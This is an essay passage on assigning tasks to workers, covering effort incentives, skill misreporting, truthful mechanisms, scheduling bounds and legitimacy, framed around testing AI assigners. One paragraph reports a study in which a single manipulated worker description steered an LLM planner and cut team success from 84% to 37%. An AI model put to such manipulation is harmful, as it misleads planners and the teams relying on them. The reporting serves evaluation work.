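How a firm assigns tasks can matter a great deal, as van der Schaar, Xiao and Zame (2016) show in *Adverse Selection, Moral Hazard and Endogenous Matching in a Dynamic Assignment Model*. In their model, a firm can see the quality of each task and how much each worker produces, but not the workers' skill or effort. A worker's output is effort multiplied by skill and task quality. Workers dislike effort and receive a fixed share of what they produce.

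After each round, the firm ranks the workers by output and gives the top producer the best task in the next round, the second the next best, and so on. Workers therefore make an effort both for their pay now and for a better task later. Once behaviour has settled, the most productive workers have the best tasks, although the firm has never measured anyone's skill.

Van der Schaar and her coauthors calculate the firm's profit for an example in which the cost of effort equals the effort squared. In the first three cases below, workers keep half of their output. In the third, they also care about future rounds as much as the present one.

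| How the firm assigns and pays | Profit |
|---|---|
| Assigns tasks at random | 1/72 |
| Knows everyone's skill and always gives better workers better tasks | 1/40 |
| Gives better tasks to the top producers of the last round | 1/30 |
| Knows everyone's skill and sets pay separately for each worker and task | 1/20 |

The second and third firms have the same assignment, but the third firm earns one-third more. Workers at the second firm keep their tasks whatever they produce, while those at the third keep theirs only by continuing to do good work. If a tester computed the full-information optimum from the outputs at the second firm, an assigner who rewarded good work could beat it and have negative regret. But a short test might not show this advantage, because the theory describes a settled state and does not explain how workers reach it.

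When effort depends on the task, this can strengthen the case for giving good tasks to good workers, but it can also reverse it. Consider two workers who are equally productive when they work equally hard. A good task yields 10 units at full effort and a poor one yields 8. The keener worker gives 95% effort on the good task and 90% on the poor one, while the other gives 80% and 50%. If the keener worker gets the good task, the total is 9.5 + 4 = 13.5. If the other worker gets it, the total is 7.2 + 8 = 15.2. The second assignment yields more because the keener worker works hard on either task, while the other works much harder on the good one.

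Van der Schaar and colleagues construct a case of this kind, in which the difficulty of extra effort rises steeply as workers approach a ceiling. Matching the best workers with the best tasks then gives the lowest profit of all possible matchings, so a firm would do better assigning tasks at random. An assigner who knew every worker's productivity but not how hard effort was for them could not tell whether it was in this situation.

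### When workers prefer a different order

Even workers who never slack can delay a project by doing tasks in the wrong order. In *Task Allocation in Networks*, Bloch, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) compare a planner who wants all tasks finished as soon as possible with workers who earn a reward for each task they complete. Each worker can do only some of the tasks. Several workers can attempt the same task, but only the first to finish gets the reward. A task is "harder" if fewer workers can do it.

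In one example, a project has a hard task and an easy one. A generalist can do both, and two specialists can do only the easy one. Each worker needs a day on average to complete a task. If the generalist starts with the hard task, the project takes 1.11 days on average. If the generalist joins the specialists on the easy task first, it takes 1.33 days, or 20% longer.

The generalist nevertheless prefers to start with the easy task, and on average completes 1.33 tasks that way instead of 1.11. Nobody else can do the hard task, so it will still be available later, while the specialists may finish the easy one at any moment. The planner wants the hard task done first, so that all three workers can help with whatever remains. Bloch and colleagues prove that with two tasks, this conflict never lengthens the project by more than about 21%.

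A higher fixed reward for the hard task makes no difference here, because the generalist will collect it eventually and has no reason to hurry. The planner must instead withdraw the higher reward once the easy task is finished, and the higher reward must be more than 1.67 times the normal one. Bloch and colleagues show that rewards fixed in advance can produce the planner's preferred order only if at least two workers can do each task.

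They also find that an extra worker can slow a project down. In the smallest version of their example, adding a fourth worker raises the average time from 1.61 to 1.65 days. The newcomer can do only one task, and having his help makes that task the easiest, which draws a more versatile colleague away from more urgent work. The result partly depends on how that colleague chose between two equally attractive tasks before the newcomer arrived. Work is no burden to the workers in this model, so the delays come from their choice of tasks and not from a lack of effort.

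### Letting workers choose their own tasks

Some companies let employees choose their own work, partly because people may work harder on tasks they have chosen. In the running example, if everyone picks their best task, all three workers choose task 1. If only the best worker's output on a task counts, the total is 9, compared with 16 for even the worst assignment.

Raveendran, Puranam and Warglien, in *Division of Labor Through Self-Selection*, simulated this choice with 50 workers and 50 tasks. In one procedure, a manager gives each open task to the best worker available. In the other, all workers pick the task they are best at, whatever their colleagues are doing. Nobody can switch tasks later. The better procedure depends on what is known at the start:

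| Known at the start | Better procedure |
|---|---|
| All workers and all tasks | The manager, who can calculate the optimum |
| All workers, while tasks appear one at a time | The manager, because workers left to themselves all take the first task |
| All tasks, while workers arrive one at a time | Self-selection if workers are highly specialised, otherwise the manager |
| Neither | No difference |

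Self-selection can win in the third case because a manager who has to place everyone immediately makes mistakes that can't be undone. An early arrival may get a task that a later specialist would have done far better. Only about half of the manager's workers end up with the task they do best, compared with all workers under self-selection, although self-selection leaves about 36% of the tasks without a worker.

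Whether it is worse to put workers on the wrong tasks or to leave some tasks undone depends on how specialised the workers are. In one highly specialised workforce, a worker has a skill of 0.78 on their best task and only 0.16 on the next best. Putting such a worker on the wrong task wastes most of their ability, which is worse than leaving some tasks undone. In a less specialised workforce, these figures are 0.14 and 0.10, so it is better to staff every task. The advantage of self-selection also disappears if the tasks depend on each other, since an unfinished task then reduces the value of others.

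Both procedures can be improved. A manager who can wait for a better candidate does better, but only with a good idea of who is likely to turn up. Workers do better if they choose the task where they would add most to the team's output. In the running example, however, workers who took turns choosing this way would average 17.67, which is no better than chance, and the same is true of an assigner who places them one by one.

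For these results, Raveendran and colleagues assume that people work equally hard under both procedures, and that a manager can see their skills as well as they can. Self-selection's advantage in the third case therefore comes purely from better matches. In the other cases, self-selection can have an advantage only if choosing makes people work harder, or if they know things about their own skills that the manager doesn't.

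The simulation doesn't estimate how much harder people would work. In the running example, workers who took turns would have to produce about 7.5% more than the matrix shows to reach 19 on average. People may also choose tasks they enjoy but do badly, which Raveendran and colleagues found to reduce performance. Someone still has to do the unpopular work. At Buurtzorg, a Dutch nursing organisation where teams divide up their own work, few nurses volunteered for administrative tasks, so the organisation introduced procedures to keep those tasks from piling up on any one person.

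### Jobs that are also rewards

In van der Schaar and her coauthors' main model, rewarding top producers with the best tasks involves no trade-off for the firm, because they are also the right people for those tasks. With promotions, there often is a trade-off. A brilliant salesperson may be a poor manager, but if selling well never leads to promotion, the sales staff have one less reason to sell.

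Benson, Li and Shue (2019) studied this conflict in *Promotions and the Peter Principle*. The Peter principle, which comes from a satirical 1969 book, is that employees tend to rise until they reach a job they can't do. The study used data from 2005 to 2011 on 38,843 sales workers at 131 American firms, 1,553 of whom became managers. It judged each manager by comparing how much the same salespeople sold under that manager and under others, so that managers didn't get credit for inheriting a strong team.

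Good salespeople were more likely to be promoted, but among those promoted, the ones with higher sales made worse managers on average. That alone doesn't prove that firms favoured strong sellers. A firm that cared only about management ability might promote many strong sellers but only the few weak sellers with exceptional management talent, and those weak sellers would then be better managers on average.

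Benson and colleagues therefore looked at borderline cases, people who got promoted because their firm happened to be promoting many others that month. Among them, the strong sellers made worse managers than the weak sellers. This suggests that firms had set a lower bar for strong sellers, because the two groups should have managed about equally well if firms cared only about finding good managers.

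The researchers estimate that average managerial quality would be 30% higher if firms promoted the people predicted to perform best as managers. Experience of sharing sales with colleagues was one useful predictor, but firms did not consistently reward it with promotion.

The firms may still have been making the right choice, since the prospect of promotion may have raised sales by enough to make up for worse management. They gave less weight to sales when managers led large teams, where a bad manager does more damage, and when sales staff already had strong financial incentives. A firm weighing motivation against management would behave this way. But Benson and colleagues did not measure how much harder people worked in the hope of promotion, so they can't say whether the firms struck the right balance.

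Firms could reward top sellers with money instead of promotions, but Benson and colleagues cite evidence that people work less hard when their peers earn more. They also cite evidence that people work harder when their superiors earn more, so promoting a top seller can turn a discouraging pay gap into a motivating one.

When an AI fills a manager's job, the effort of the workers it didn't choose depends on what they think it takes to be chosen next time. A tester can easily score how well the chosen person would manage, but that score leaves out the effect on everyone else. To include it, the test needs several rounds and workers who react to the AI's earlier promotions.

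### Tasks that teach

An assignment can also change what workers are able to do. Suppose that each round C spends on task 3 raises C's output there by 2 units, from 1 up to a maximum of 7, and that nobody else learns anything. Over five rounds, the two best options compare as follows:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3-B1-C2 (no training) | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 19 | 95 |
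| A2-B1-C3 (C learns task 3) | 17 | 19 | 21 | 23 | 23 | 103 |

Training C reduces output by 2 units in the first round and breaks even over three rounds. A2-B1-C3 is therefore the right way to start a five-round test, but a marker who scored only the first round would give it −0.5. It may also look like exploration, since the assigner gives up output now for more later, but the purpose of training is to change what C can do rather than to find it out. Asking the AI for its estimates, including those for later rounds, can show which purpose it had in mind.

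When people choose who serves them, they tend to provide too little training of this kind. *Task Allocation and On-the-job Training*, by Baccara, Lee and Yariv, models clients who can wait for a senior or see a junior immediately. Seniors give better service, but juniors need clients to gain experience and become seniors. Clients choose seniors too often, which makes queues longer and leaves juniors with little practice. In the model, a central assigner can correct this, and the benefit is greater when tasks arrive faster and when training methods improve.

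### Can the tester simply write an effort rule?

In a simulation, the tester decides how workers react. A program can apply any rule for effort to every possible assignment and find the best assignment, which gives the test a ground truth again. With six workers there are only 720 assignments, so even a rule that depends on colleagues' tasks is easy to handle. Learning and promotions take more computation because the program has to search several rounds ahead, but small cases remain manageable.

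The difficulty is choosing the rule. Here are the totals for the four best assignments in the running example under four rules, where workers who are unhappy give 70%:

| Who is unhappy | A3-B1-C2 | A1-B3-C2 | A2-B3-C1 | A3-B2-C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 19 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Anyone who has task 3 | 17.2 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.2 |
| Only A, and only on task 3 | 17.2 | 18 | 18 | 16.2 |
| Anyone whose favourite task goes to someone worse at it | 17.2 | 18 | 14.4 | 14.4 |

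All four rules are plausible, but they give different answers. A2-B3-C1 ties for best under the third rule, with a normalised score of 1, but scores −0.61 under the fourth because A and B both resent C doing task 1. An AI that chose this assignment would look like an excellent manager or a poor one depending on which rule the tester coded.

Sometimes the choice of rule matters less. For example, A3-B1-C2 is never more than 0.8 units below the best total in the table. A tester can therefore score the same choices under several rules and rely on a result only if it holds under most of them. The tester should also report whether the AI knew the rule. If it didn't, the AI also has to find out what upsets people, so it needs some chance to learn this from conversations or earlier rounds.

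Another option is to let LLMs play the workers and decide how hard to work. The tester would then have to run each assignment many times to estimate its output, and the LLMs might not react as people do. In the leadership experiment by Weidmann, Xu and Deming, for example, encouragement seemed to help only the human teams. This difference is less of a problem if the goal is to test how well an AI can run a team of AI agents, because the tester can measure how those agents' output changes between assignments without needing a theory of resentment.

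## What happens when workers misreport their skills?

An assigner who asks workers about their skills relies on their honesty, but workers often care which task they get. Suppose each worker in the running example earns their own output. The best assignment puts A on task 3, where A earns 6, but A could earn 9 on task 1. A therefore tells the truth about task 1 and claims to produce nothing on tasks 2 and 3. The assignment with the highest reported total is then A1-B3-C2, which gives A task 1 and produces 18 instead of 19. The assigner's normalised score is only 0.25, even though it chose the best assignment for the reported skills.

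A smaller lie would have the same result: A could claim 7 on task 2 and 4 on task 3, instead of the true 8 and 6. A could also claim 11 on task 1, but the assigner would soon notice that A produces only 9. Understating is safer because A never has to do tasks 2 and 3.

### Making honesty pay

One remedy is to charge workers for the tasks they take. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, named after three economists, charges each worker what their presence costs the others:

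1. Every worker reports an output for each task, and the assigner finds the assignment with the highest reported total.
2. For each worker, the assigner calculates the most that the others could produce if that worker were absent, and subtracts what the others produce in the chosen assignment.
3. Each worker keeps their own output and pays the difference.

If everyone is honest, the running example comes out like this:

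| Worker | Most the others could produce alone | What they produce in A3-B1-C2 | Charge | Worker keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (task 3) | 13 | 13 | 0 | 6 |
| B (task 1) | 14 | 11 | 3 | 5 |
| C (task 2) | 16 | 14 | 2 | 3 |

The charges for tasks 1, 2 and 3 are 3, 2 and 0, the same as the task prices used to prove that 19 is optimal. If A lies to get task 1, B and C produce only 9 instead of 13. A is then charged 4 and keeps 9 − 4 = 5, which is less than the 6 A would have kept by being honest.

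The rule works because it gives A the same goal as the assigner. A ends up with the team's total output (A's own plus B's and C's) minus 13, and A cannot change the 13 because it depends only on what B and C report. A therefore wants the total to be as high as possible, and the assigner can find the highest total only if A reports honestly. Even if B and C lie, A cannot gain by lying too. A rule with this property is called strategy-proof. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) proves this for any problem where the objective is the sum of what the outcome is worth to each participant.

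### Where the rule breaks down

The rule assumes that the assigner can collect payments, that workers value output and money on the same scale, and that workers don't collude. In the running example, B and C could pay A to claim 8 on task 3 instead of 6. The assignment would stay the same, but B's charge would fall from 3 to 1 and C's from 2 to 0, saving them 4 units in total, some of which they could give to A. According to *Eliciting Preferences to Assign Positions and Compensation*, essentially the only way to make a rule that assigns both jobs and payments immune to bribes is to ignore what people report.

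Workers also need to know their own skills. If C sincerely expects to produce 5 units on task 3 but produces only 1, the team loses 2 units, as before. C's own payoff also falls by 2, because C pays nothing but keeps only the 1 unit produced there. C therefore has good reason to find out how much C can really produce, but the rule doesn't provide that information.

The assigner also has to find the true optimum. Nisan and Ronen warn that replacing the exact calculation with an approximation usually gives people a reason to lie again. Suppose an AI announces these charges but assigns tasks by repeatedly picking the largest number left in the reported matrix, and uses the same shortcut to calculate what the others could produce alone. If A reports honestly, A gets task 1, pays 6 and keeps 3. If A claims to be useless at tasks 1 and 2, A gets task 3, pays nothing and keeps 6. The lie also raises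 the team's output from 16 to 19, because it happens to correct the AI's mistake.

Some people misreport even when honesty is their best strategy. *Strategic behavior in a strategy proof environment* examines rankings that applicants submitted to a centralised match in 2014 and 2015. Some programmes offered places both with and without funding, so some misreports were obvious, such as ranking a programme's unfunded place above its funded one. Of 704 rankings where such a misreport was possible, 137 (19.5%) contained one. The applicants were well educated, had a lot at stake and had been told that honesty was the best strategy. A tester who uses a strategy-proof rule therefore cannot assume that people, or LLMs playing workers, will report honestly.

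### Assigning tasks without money

Many organisations cannot or will not charge people for a better job. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*, give examples such as committee seats, household chores and student housing. In these cases, the simplest way to get honest choices is random serial dictatorship. The organiser puts people in a random order, and each person in turn picks their favourite from what is left. Nobody can gain by picking anything else.

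In the running example, workers who take turns in random order do no better on average than under random assignment. Workers gain nothing by lying under this method, but it doesn't use what they know about their skills.

Picking a favourite doesn't show how strongly a person prefers it. Hylland and Zeckhauser illustrate this with three people who rank three jobs in the same order. The first two value the jobs at 100, 10 and 0, and the third values them at 100, 80 and 0. Under random serial dictatorship, everyone has a one-in-three chance of each job, which is worth 36.7 to each of the first two and 60 to the third. Everyone would be better off if the third person took the middle job and the other two tossed a coin for the best one. The first two would then expect 50 each, and the third would get 80.

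Their solution is a simulated market with play money. People report how much they value each job, and the organiser uses these reports to simulate everyone spending a budget on chances of getting the jobs. Prices adjust until the chances add up to one person per job, and a lottery then assigns the jobs. In the example, if everyone has one unit to spend, prices of 2, 1 and 0 produce the better result. The first two people each buy half a chance of the best job, and the third buys the middle job outright.

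With the same budgets, honest workers in the running example would face prices of 1.8, 1.2 and 0 for tasks 1, 2 and 3. C, for whom task 2 is almost as good as task 1, buys a five-in-six chance of task 2. B buys a five-in-nine chance of task 1, and A buys the remaining chances of both. The average total is 18.22, a normalised score of 0.42, so the market recovers part of what random serial dictatorship loses.

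However, Hylland and Zeckhauser promise honest reporting only when there are many people for each kind of job, so that one person's report hardly affects the prices. With three workers, A can raise their expected output from 7.67 to 7.69 by claiming 8.25 instead of 8 on task 2, which makes task 2 more expensive and task 1 cheaper. The prices can also be hard to calculate. *Computational Hardness of the Hylland-Zeckhauser Scheme* (2021) proves that even finding approximate prices is PPAD-complete, meaning that a solution always exists but nobody knows a fast method that works in every case.

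A method that seems sensible can encourage far more lying. In 1977, Harvard College assigned first-year students to houses by filling as many first choices as possible, then second choices, and so on. A student whose favourite house was popular could do better by listing a less popular house first, because that house might be full by the time the college considered second choices. Hylland and Zeckhauser report that administrators believed many students did this.

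Honest methods without payments are also limited in what they can guarantee. Filos-Ratsikas, Frederiksen and Zhang (2014), in *Social welfare in one-sided matchings*, measure how much people value the jobs they get, with each person's values scaled to run from 0 to 1 or to add up to 1. For n people, random serial dictatorship guarantees a share of the highest possible total value proportional to 1/√n, so the guarantee roughly halves when the number of people quadruples. They prove that no honest method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

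If the values are not on a common scale, no honest method can give a useful guarantee. *Social Welfare in One-sided Matching Markets without Money* (2011) explains why random serial dictatorship can do so badly in this case. Almost all of the best total may come from one person getting one particular job, and a random order will probably give that job to someone else. Workers' outputs are not on a common scale either, so if an AI has to rely on workers' claims and cannot pay them or verify what they say, comparing its results with the full-information optimum may hold it to a standard that no honest method could meet.

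### When the goal is to finish early

Payments make it possible to reach the highest total output while keeping workers honest, but this doesn't work for every goal. Nisan and Ronen consider assigning tasks to machines whose owners know how long each task would take and want to maximise their own profit. A machine can do several tasks, and the aim is to finish all the tasks as early as possible.

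The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule gives each task to the fastest worker and pays that worker an amount equal to the time the second-fastest would need. Workers then have no reason to lie about their speed, but the rule minimises the total hours worked rather than the time until the last task is done. Suppose a team of five has five tasks, and one worker needs 10 hours for any task while the others need 11. The rule gives all five tasks to the fastest worker, who finishes after 50 hours, although the team could finish in 11 hours if each worker took one task.

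With n workers, this rule can produce a schedule that takes up to n times as long as the best one. Nisan and Ronen proved that no rule without randomness can guarantee a factor below 2 if it makes honest reporting each worker's best strategy, and they conjectured that no such rule can guarantee less than n. *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács, 2023) proves this, even for rules with unlimited computing power. If the times are known, a fast algorithm can always find a schedule that takes at most twice as long as the best one.

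Random choices lower the best guaranteed factor, but only by about half. Call a randomised rule "honest" if lying cannot raise anyone's expected profit. In 2026, three papers proved that no randomised honest rule for n workers can guarantee a factor below (n + 1)/2: *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling* by Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues, *Sharp Bounds for Truthful-in-Expectation Scheduling* by Li, and *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* by Wang, Xu and Zhang. Li also describes a rule that reaches this limit for seven or more workers. With nine workers, the best guarantee is therefore a factor of 9 without randomness and 5 with it.

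Li explains the limit with an example of nine workers, one of them central. The central worker has a one-day task that nobody else can do in a reasonable time. There are eight more one-day tasks, each of which only the central worker and a different colleague can do. The team can finish in a day if everyone takes one task. But a rule that assigns each shared task separately gives it to either of the two equally fast workers with equal probability. The central worker then has 1 + 8/2 = 5 days of work on average. The difficult part of the proof is showing that honest rules cannot avoid this by taking the other tasks into account.

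These are worst cases, and typical losses can be much smaller. Christodoulou and colleagues mention a result that, under certain assumptions about random working times, the loss from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule grows far more slowly than the number of workers. If the assigner can see how long each task actually took before paying for it, a rule described by Nisan and Ronen gives workers a reason to report honestly and finds the best schedule. Calculating that schedule can take impractically long, however.

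### Honest mistakes

Workers can mislead an assigner without meaning to. *StaffPro* treats even direct self-assessments with caution, because their accuracy depends on a worker's self-awareness and objectivity as well as honesty. Wanting a job is not a reliable sign of being good at it either, as Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues found among people who wanted to manage.

If a worker overstates their output by the same amount on every task, the same assignment still looks best, as long as everyone gets exactly one task. The overstatement would matter if the assigner were also choosing who joins the team. But if C doubles every figure, C's reported advantage on task 1 over task 2 doubles too. Three assignments then tie for best on the reported figures, and only one of them is actually the best.

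An assigner can reduce this problem by asking how much more a worker would produce on one task than on another, since these differences determine the assignment. Workers still have to judge the differences correctly, and an assigner cannot tell from a single report whether a worker is lying or mistaken. If A sincerely believed 4 was the most A could produce on task 3, and slightly underestimated task 2 as well, the result would be the same as with the smaller lie at the start of this section.

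### What a leader can check

The most direct check is a work sample. In the opening example, one trial of A on task 3 would show an output of 6 and restore the best assignment, even if the assigner still believed A's claim about task 2. But a trial exposes exaggeration better than false modesty, because workers can't produce more than they are capable of but can easily work slowly, as A could by producing only 4.

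The assigner can also ask colleagues, but they may have interests of their own. If A moves from task 1 to task 3, B moves from task 3 to task 1 and produces 8 instead of 4. B therefore has a reason to expose A's lie, but also to exaggerate A's skill at task 3. C has task 2 in both cases and gains nothing from the switch, so C is the better witness. An assigner who asks several people should consider what each would gain from the answer, because averaging their opinions does not help if they all benefit from the same lie.

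Reputation can help when people work together over a longer period. An assigner can record what workers promised and what they delivered, and discount the claims of those who often promise too much. This doesn't catch A, who produces the promised 9 on task 1. To catch A, the assigner would have to try A on another task from time to time.

The assigner also can't easily punish A through assignments alone. Once the assigner discovers the lie and moves A to task 3, A earns 6, the same as an honest A would have earned from the start, so A loses nothing by lying. The assigner can't threaten A with a worse task, because task 3 is already the one on which A earns least. If the assigner dismissed A, the team would lose 6 units a round. A fine could work, but it has to be large if checks are rare. If the assigner checks one claim in ten and A gains 3 units by lying, the fine has to be more than 30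 units.

### Have LLM assigners faced dishonest workers?

The LLM assigners described earlier mostly received information they could trust, so they had to use it but not judge whether it was true. In the cooking experiment by Amayuelas and colleagues, the informed planner got measured success rates rather than the workers' own claims. In the scheduling test by Fish and colleagues, the feedback stated as fact that one worker was better suited to a task than another.

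*StaffPro* comes closer by including errors in its simulated skill reports, but those errors are random and don't depend on which task a worker wants. It also assumes that workers never lie about their preferences. If A claimed to dislike task 3 in order to get task 1, *StaffPro* would treat this as a true preference.

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* that one manipulated worker description could reduce an LLM-run team's success rate from 84% to 37%. The description steered the planner without stating anything false about the worker's skills, so the experiment did not test exaggeration.

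### Adding liars to a test

A tester can add dishonest workers to a hidden-skill test by programming how they lie. The best achievable result remains well defined because the tester knows how likely each lie is. Suppose B and C are honest and A reports outputs of 9, 0 and 0. The report is true in half of the matrices where A gives it. In the other half, A's real outputs are 9, 8 and 6.

| Assigner's choice | If A is honest | If A is lying | Average |
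|---|---|---|---|
| Believe A (A1-B3-C2) | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Disbelieve A (A3-B1-C2) | 13 | 19 | 16 |
| Try A on task 3 first, then choose | 18 | 19 | 18.5 |

Without a trial, the assigner should believe A, even though A may be lying. Wrongly trusting a liar loses 1 unit, while wrongly suspecting an honest worker loses 5, so disbelief is better only if more than five in six such reports are false. An AI that is fooled here may have made the right decision, so the tester should compare its average result with the best achievable one instead of marking it down for every lie it believed. A trial is worthwhile if the loss from running it is less than half a unit per round of work that follows, provided liars work normally during the trial.

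The test should include honest workers, and the AI should not know in advance who they are. Otherwise, an AI could appear good at detecting lies by suspecting everyone. The tester can also vary how common lying is and see whether the AI adjusts how often it checks. If it checks as often when one worker in ten lies as when half do, it is either wasting trials in the first case or missing lies in the second.

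Fixed liars keep lying in the same way whatever the AI does, but real workers would change their claims if the AI started to check them. A more demanding standard is an equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own behaviour. Suppose the AI runs a solver on the workers' claims, which can range from 0 to 10, and chooses at random if several assignments tie. Each worker still earns their own output. In one equilibrium, all three workers claim 10 on tasks 1 and 2 and 0 on task 3. All six assignments then tie, and the average total output is 17.67, no better than chance.

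But in another equilibrium, B claims 10 on task 1 and 0 on the other two. Four assignments then tie for best, and the average rises to 18. The same AI with the same workers could therefore score 0 or 0.25, depending on which equilibrium the workers reach, so the tester has no single benchmark for the score. If the AI can charge for tasks, this problem largely disappears. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, each worker does best by being honest, whatever the others do, so the tester can use 19 as the target.

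An equilibrium is hard even to define for an AI that decides case by case, because the workers would have to predict how it will treat their claims. A practical alternative is to run the test with several fixed types of liar, each with its own best achievable result, then again with LLM workers that want their favourite task and can learn from earlier rounds. The LLM runs would have no exact ground truth. Still, a much lower score on them would suggest that the AI can handle familiar lies but not workers who adapt to it.

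## What happens when workers do not accept the assigner's authority?

In a task-assignment test, the program carries out whatever assignment the AI submits, but workers in an organisation can choose how to respond to an assigner's decision. Even workers who report their skills honestly and do not object to their tasks may feel that this particular assigner has no right to tell them what to do.

An assigner has legitimacy if workers believe it has the right to decide. *Legitimacy, Communication and Leadership in the Turnaround Game* (Brandts, Cooper and Weber, 2014) uses the psychologist Tom Tyler's definition, in which legitimacy leads people to believe that an authority is "appropriate, proper and just". Believing that an assigner has this right is different from liking the task. In the running example, A may hate task 3 but do it properly because the decision was the manager's to make.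 If a colleague simply started giving orders, A might refuse to take task 3 from them, even if A enjoyed it.

Suppose the assigner announces the optimum, A3-B1-C2, and B and C accept it. The result still depends on A:

| A's response | What happens | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts | A3-B1-C2 | 19 |
| Bargains for task 1 | A1-B3-C2 | 18 |
| Complies in form only, at half effort | A3-B1-C2 | 16 |
| Refuses or leaves | B1 and C2, with nobody on task 3 | 13 |

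A marker who looks only at the announced assignment gives it a normalised score of 1 in all four cases, but the actual output has a normalised score of −3.5 if A leaves.

### The same rule, voted for or imposed

To measure the effect of legitimacy, an experimenter has to keep the decision the same and change how people reach it. Dal Bó, Foster and Putterman (2010), in *Institutions and Behavior*, did this with 276 students at Brown University. The students were split into groups of four and played in pairs that changed at random every round. Two players who cooperated got 50 points each, and two who defected got 40 each. A player who defected against a cooperator got 60, and the cooperator got 10.

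After ten rounds, each group voted on a fine that would reduce the 60 points to 48. A computer then chose at random whether to count the votes. If the votes did not count, it also chose at random whether to impose the fine. The players learned whether there was a fine and whether their votes had decided this, and then played ten more rounds. Even with the fine, cooperating was the better choice only for a player who was at least 94% sure that the other would cooperate too.

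In the first round after the vote, 72% of players cooperated if their group had voted for the fine, compared with 50% if the computer had imposed it. Part of this difference arises because groups that vote for a fine contain more people who are willing to cooperate. Dal Bó and his coauthors therefore compared people who had voted the same way:

| Player's own vote | Cooperation when the group chose the fine | Cooperation when the computer imposed it |
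|---|---|---|
| For the fine | 82% | 58% |
| Against the fine | 41% | 42% |

Groups that chose the fine cooperated about 55 percentage points more than groups that voted it down. The researchers attribute about 4 of these points to differences between the groups' members, 36 to the fine itself and 14 to the players having chosen it.

Opponents of the fine at first cooperated no more when they had lost a vote than when the computer had overruled everyone, although only 17 opponents had lost a vote. From the third to the sixth round after the vote, they cooperated more if the group had chosen the fine. This was partly because they met more partners who cooperated, so acceptance by some workers may eventually influence others.

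Voting does not always have this effect. *The Democracy Effect* confirmed the effect in the same data with a new statistical method, but found none in an experiment where people did real work and their pay did not depend on anyone else's effort. Perhaps a vote helps mainly when people need reassurance that others will do their part. If so, it may do little for a team whose members work separately, which is the case the skill matrix describes.

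### What elected leaders did differently

Brandts and his coauthors studied leaders instead of rules. They put 295 students into 59 groups of five, and each student chose how many of 40 working hours to spend on a common project. Students lost 5 points for each hour they spent on it, and everyone received a bonus, at first 6 points, for each hour worked by whoever worked least. A student who went from 0 to 10 hours would lose 50 points if anyone else stayed at zero, and gain only 10 if everyone followed. After six rounds, the lowest effort was zero in 55 of the 59 groups.

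The researchers then gave some groups a leader who could send messages to the others. They chose some leaders at random and let other groups elect theirs. They also raised the bonus to 10 points in half of the conditions. The groups played 12 more rounds, and the lowest effort in each group averaged as follows over the last six:

| | No leader | Random leader | Elected leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus of 6 points | 0 hours | 19.8 hours | 25.5 hours |
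| Bonus of 10 points | 5.2 hours | 30.3 hours | 38.7 hours |

Having a leader at all made a much larger difference than electing one. The extra 6 to 8 hours under elected leaders are also less certain, because they are significant only at the 10% level in the main analysis.

Brandts and colleagues found no sign that people follow leaders more readily when they have elected them. The same message had about the same effect whoever sent it. Elected leaders did better because they more often urged everyone to work 40 hours and explained why. Once the researchers accounted for what leaders wrote in their first message, this advantage disappeared. Voters hadn't picked better leaders either. They favoured people who had done well in a trivia quiz and worked hard earlier, but neither quality led to better results.

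The researchers suggest that being elected made leaders feel more responsible for their groups. They also mention an earlier experiment in which people followed elected leaders' suggestions slightly more closely, but the voters had read each candidate's proposals first, so the winners may have had better ideas. A tester could check whether a mandate changes an AI leader's behaviour by telling it in some runs that the workers elected it and comparing its messages with those from the other runs.

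### When an algorithm hands out the work

The most direct evidence on assigners comes from a warehouse of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. *The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with workers who collect products from shelves according to lists. For 15 days, half of the workers got their lists from a person, and the other half from a machine that appeared to use an algorithm. The same rule actually assigned the lists in both groups.

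Workers who got their lists from the machine rated the process as fairer by about one standard deviation, and they picked products 15.6% to 17.9% more efficiently. The effect lasted beyond the first day, when novelty might have explained it, and a second field experiment with different workers gave similar results. UCLA Anderson Review's *Startling Productivity Leap* reports that the first experiment covered nearly 4,500 lists but only 50 workers, which the researchers call a small number. The gain was largest among workers especially sensitive to fairness.

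A difference this large could matter more than the choice of assignment. If everyone in the running example produced 15.6% more for an assigner they considered fair, even the worst assignment would yield 18.5, more than any assignment except the optimum would yield under the other assigner.

Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms* reports that Bai attributes the gain to the workers' belief that the procedure was fair, since the machine did not distribute the work more fairly. But these workers all did the same kind of task, and to them fairness mostly meant equal treatment. UCLA Anderson Review points out that people in other jobs may want recognition for their individual contributions. An algorithm that assigns A to task 3 because of comparative advantage treats A differently from B and C, so A might not see it as fair.

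Reactions elsewhere have been much less favourable. *Three ways 'algorithmic management' makes work more stressful and less satisfying* (Parker and Parent-Rocheleau, 2021) concludes from a review of 45 studies that people dislike working under algorithms. Such systems are most common on platforms for short-term jobs, such as Uber. *Experimental Evidence That AI-Managed Workers Tolerate Lower Pay Without Demotivation* (Dong, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025) notes that ride-hailing and delivery workers under AI management often work longer hours for less money. Some workers respond by gaming the system, leaving the platform or organising resistance. They may object to the pay and hours as much as to having a machine assign their work.

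*Algorithm as Boss or Coworker*, from the National University of Singapore, used a field experiment with gig workers to compare a collaborative form of algorithmic control with the traditional form and with no algorithm. Workers under the collaborative form reported the strongest sense of autonomy and of being good at their jobs.

### An algorithm that knew less than the managers

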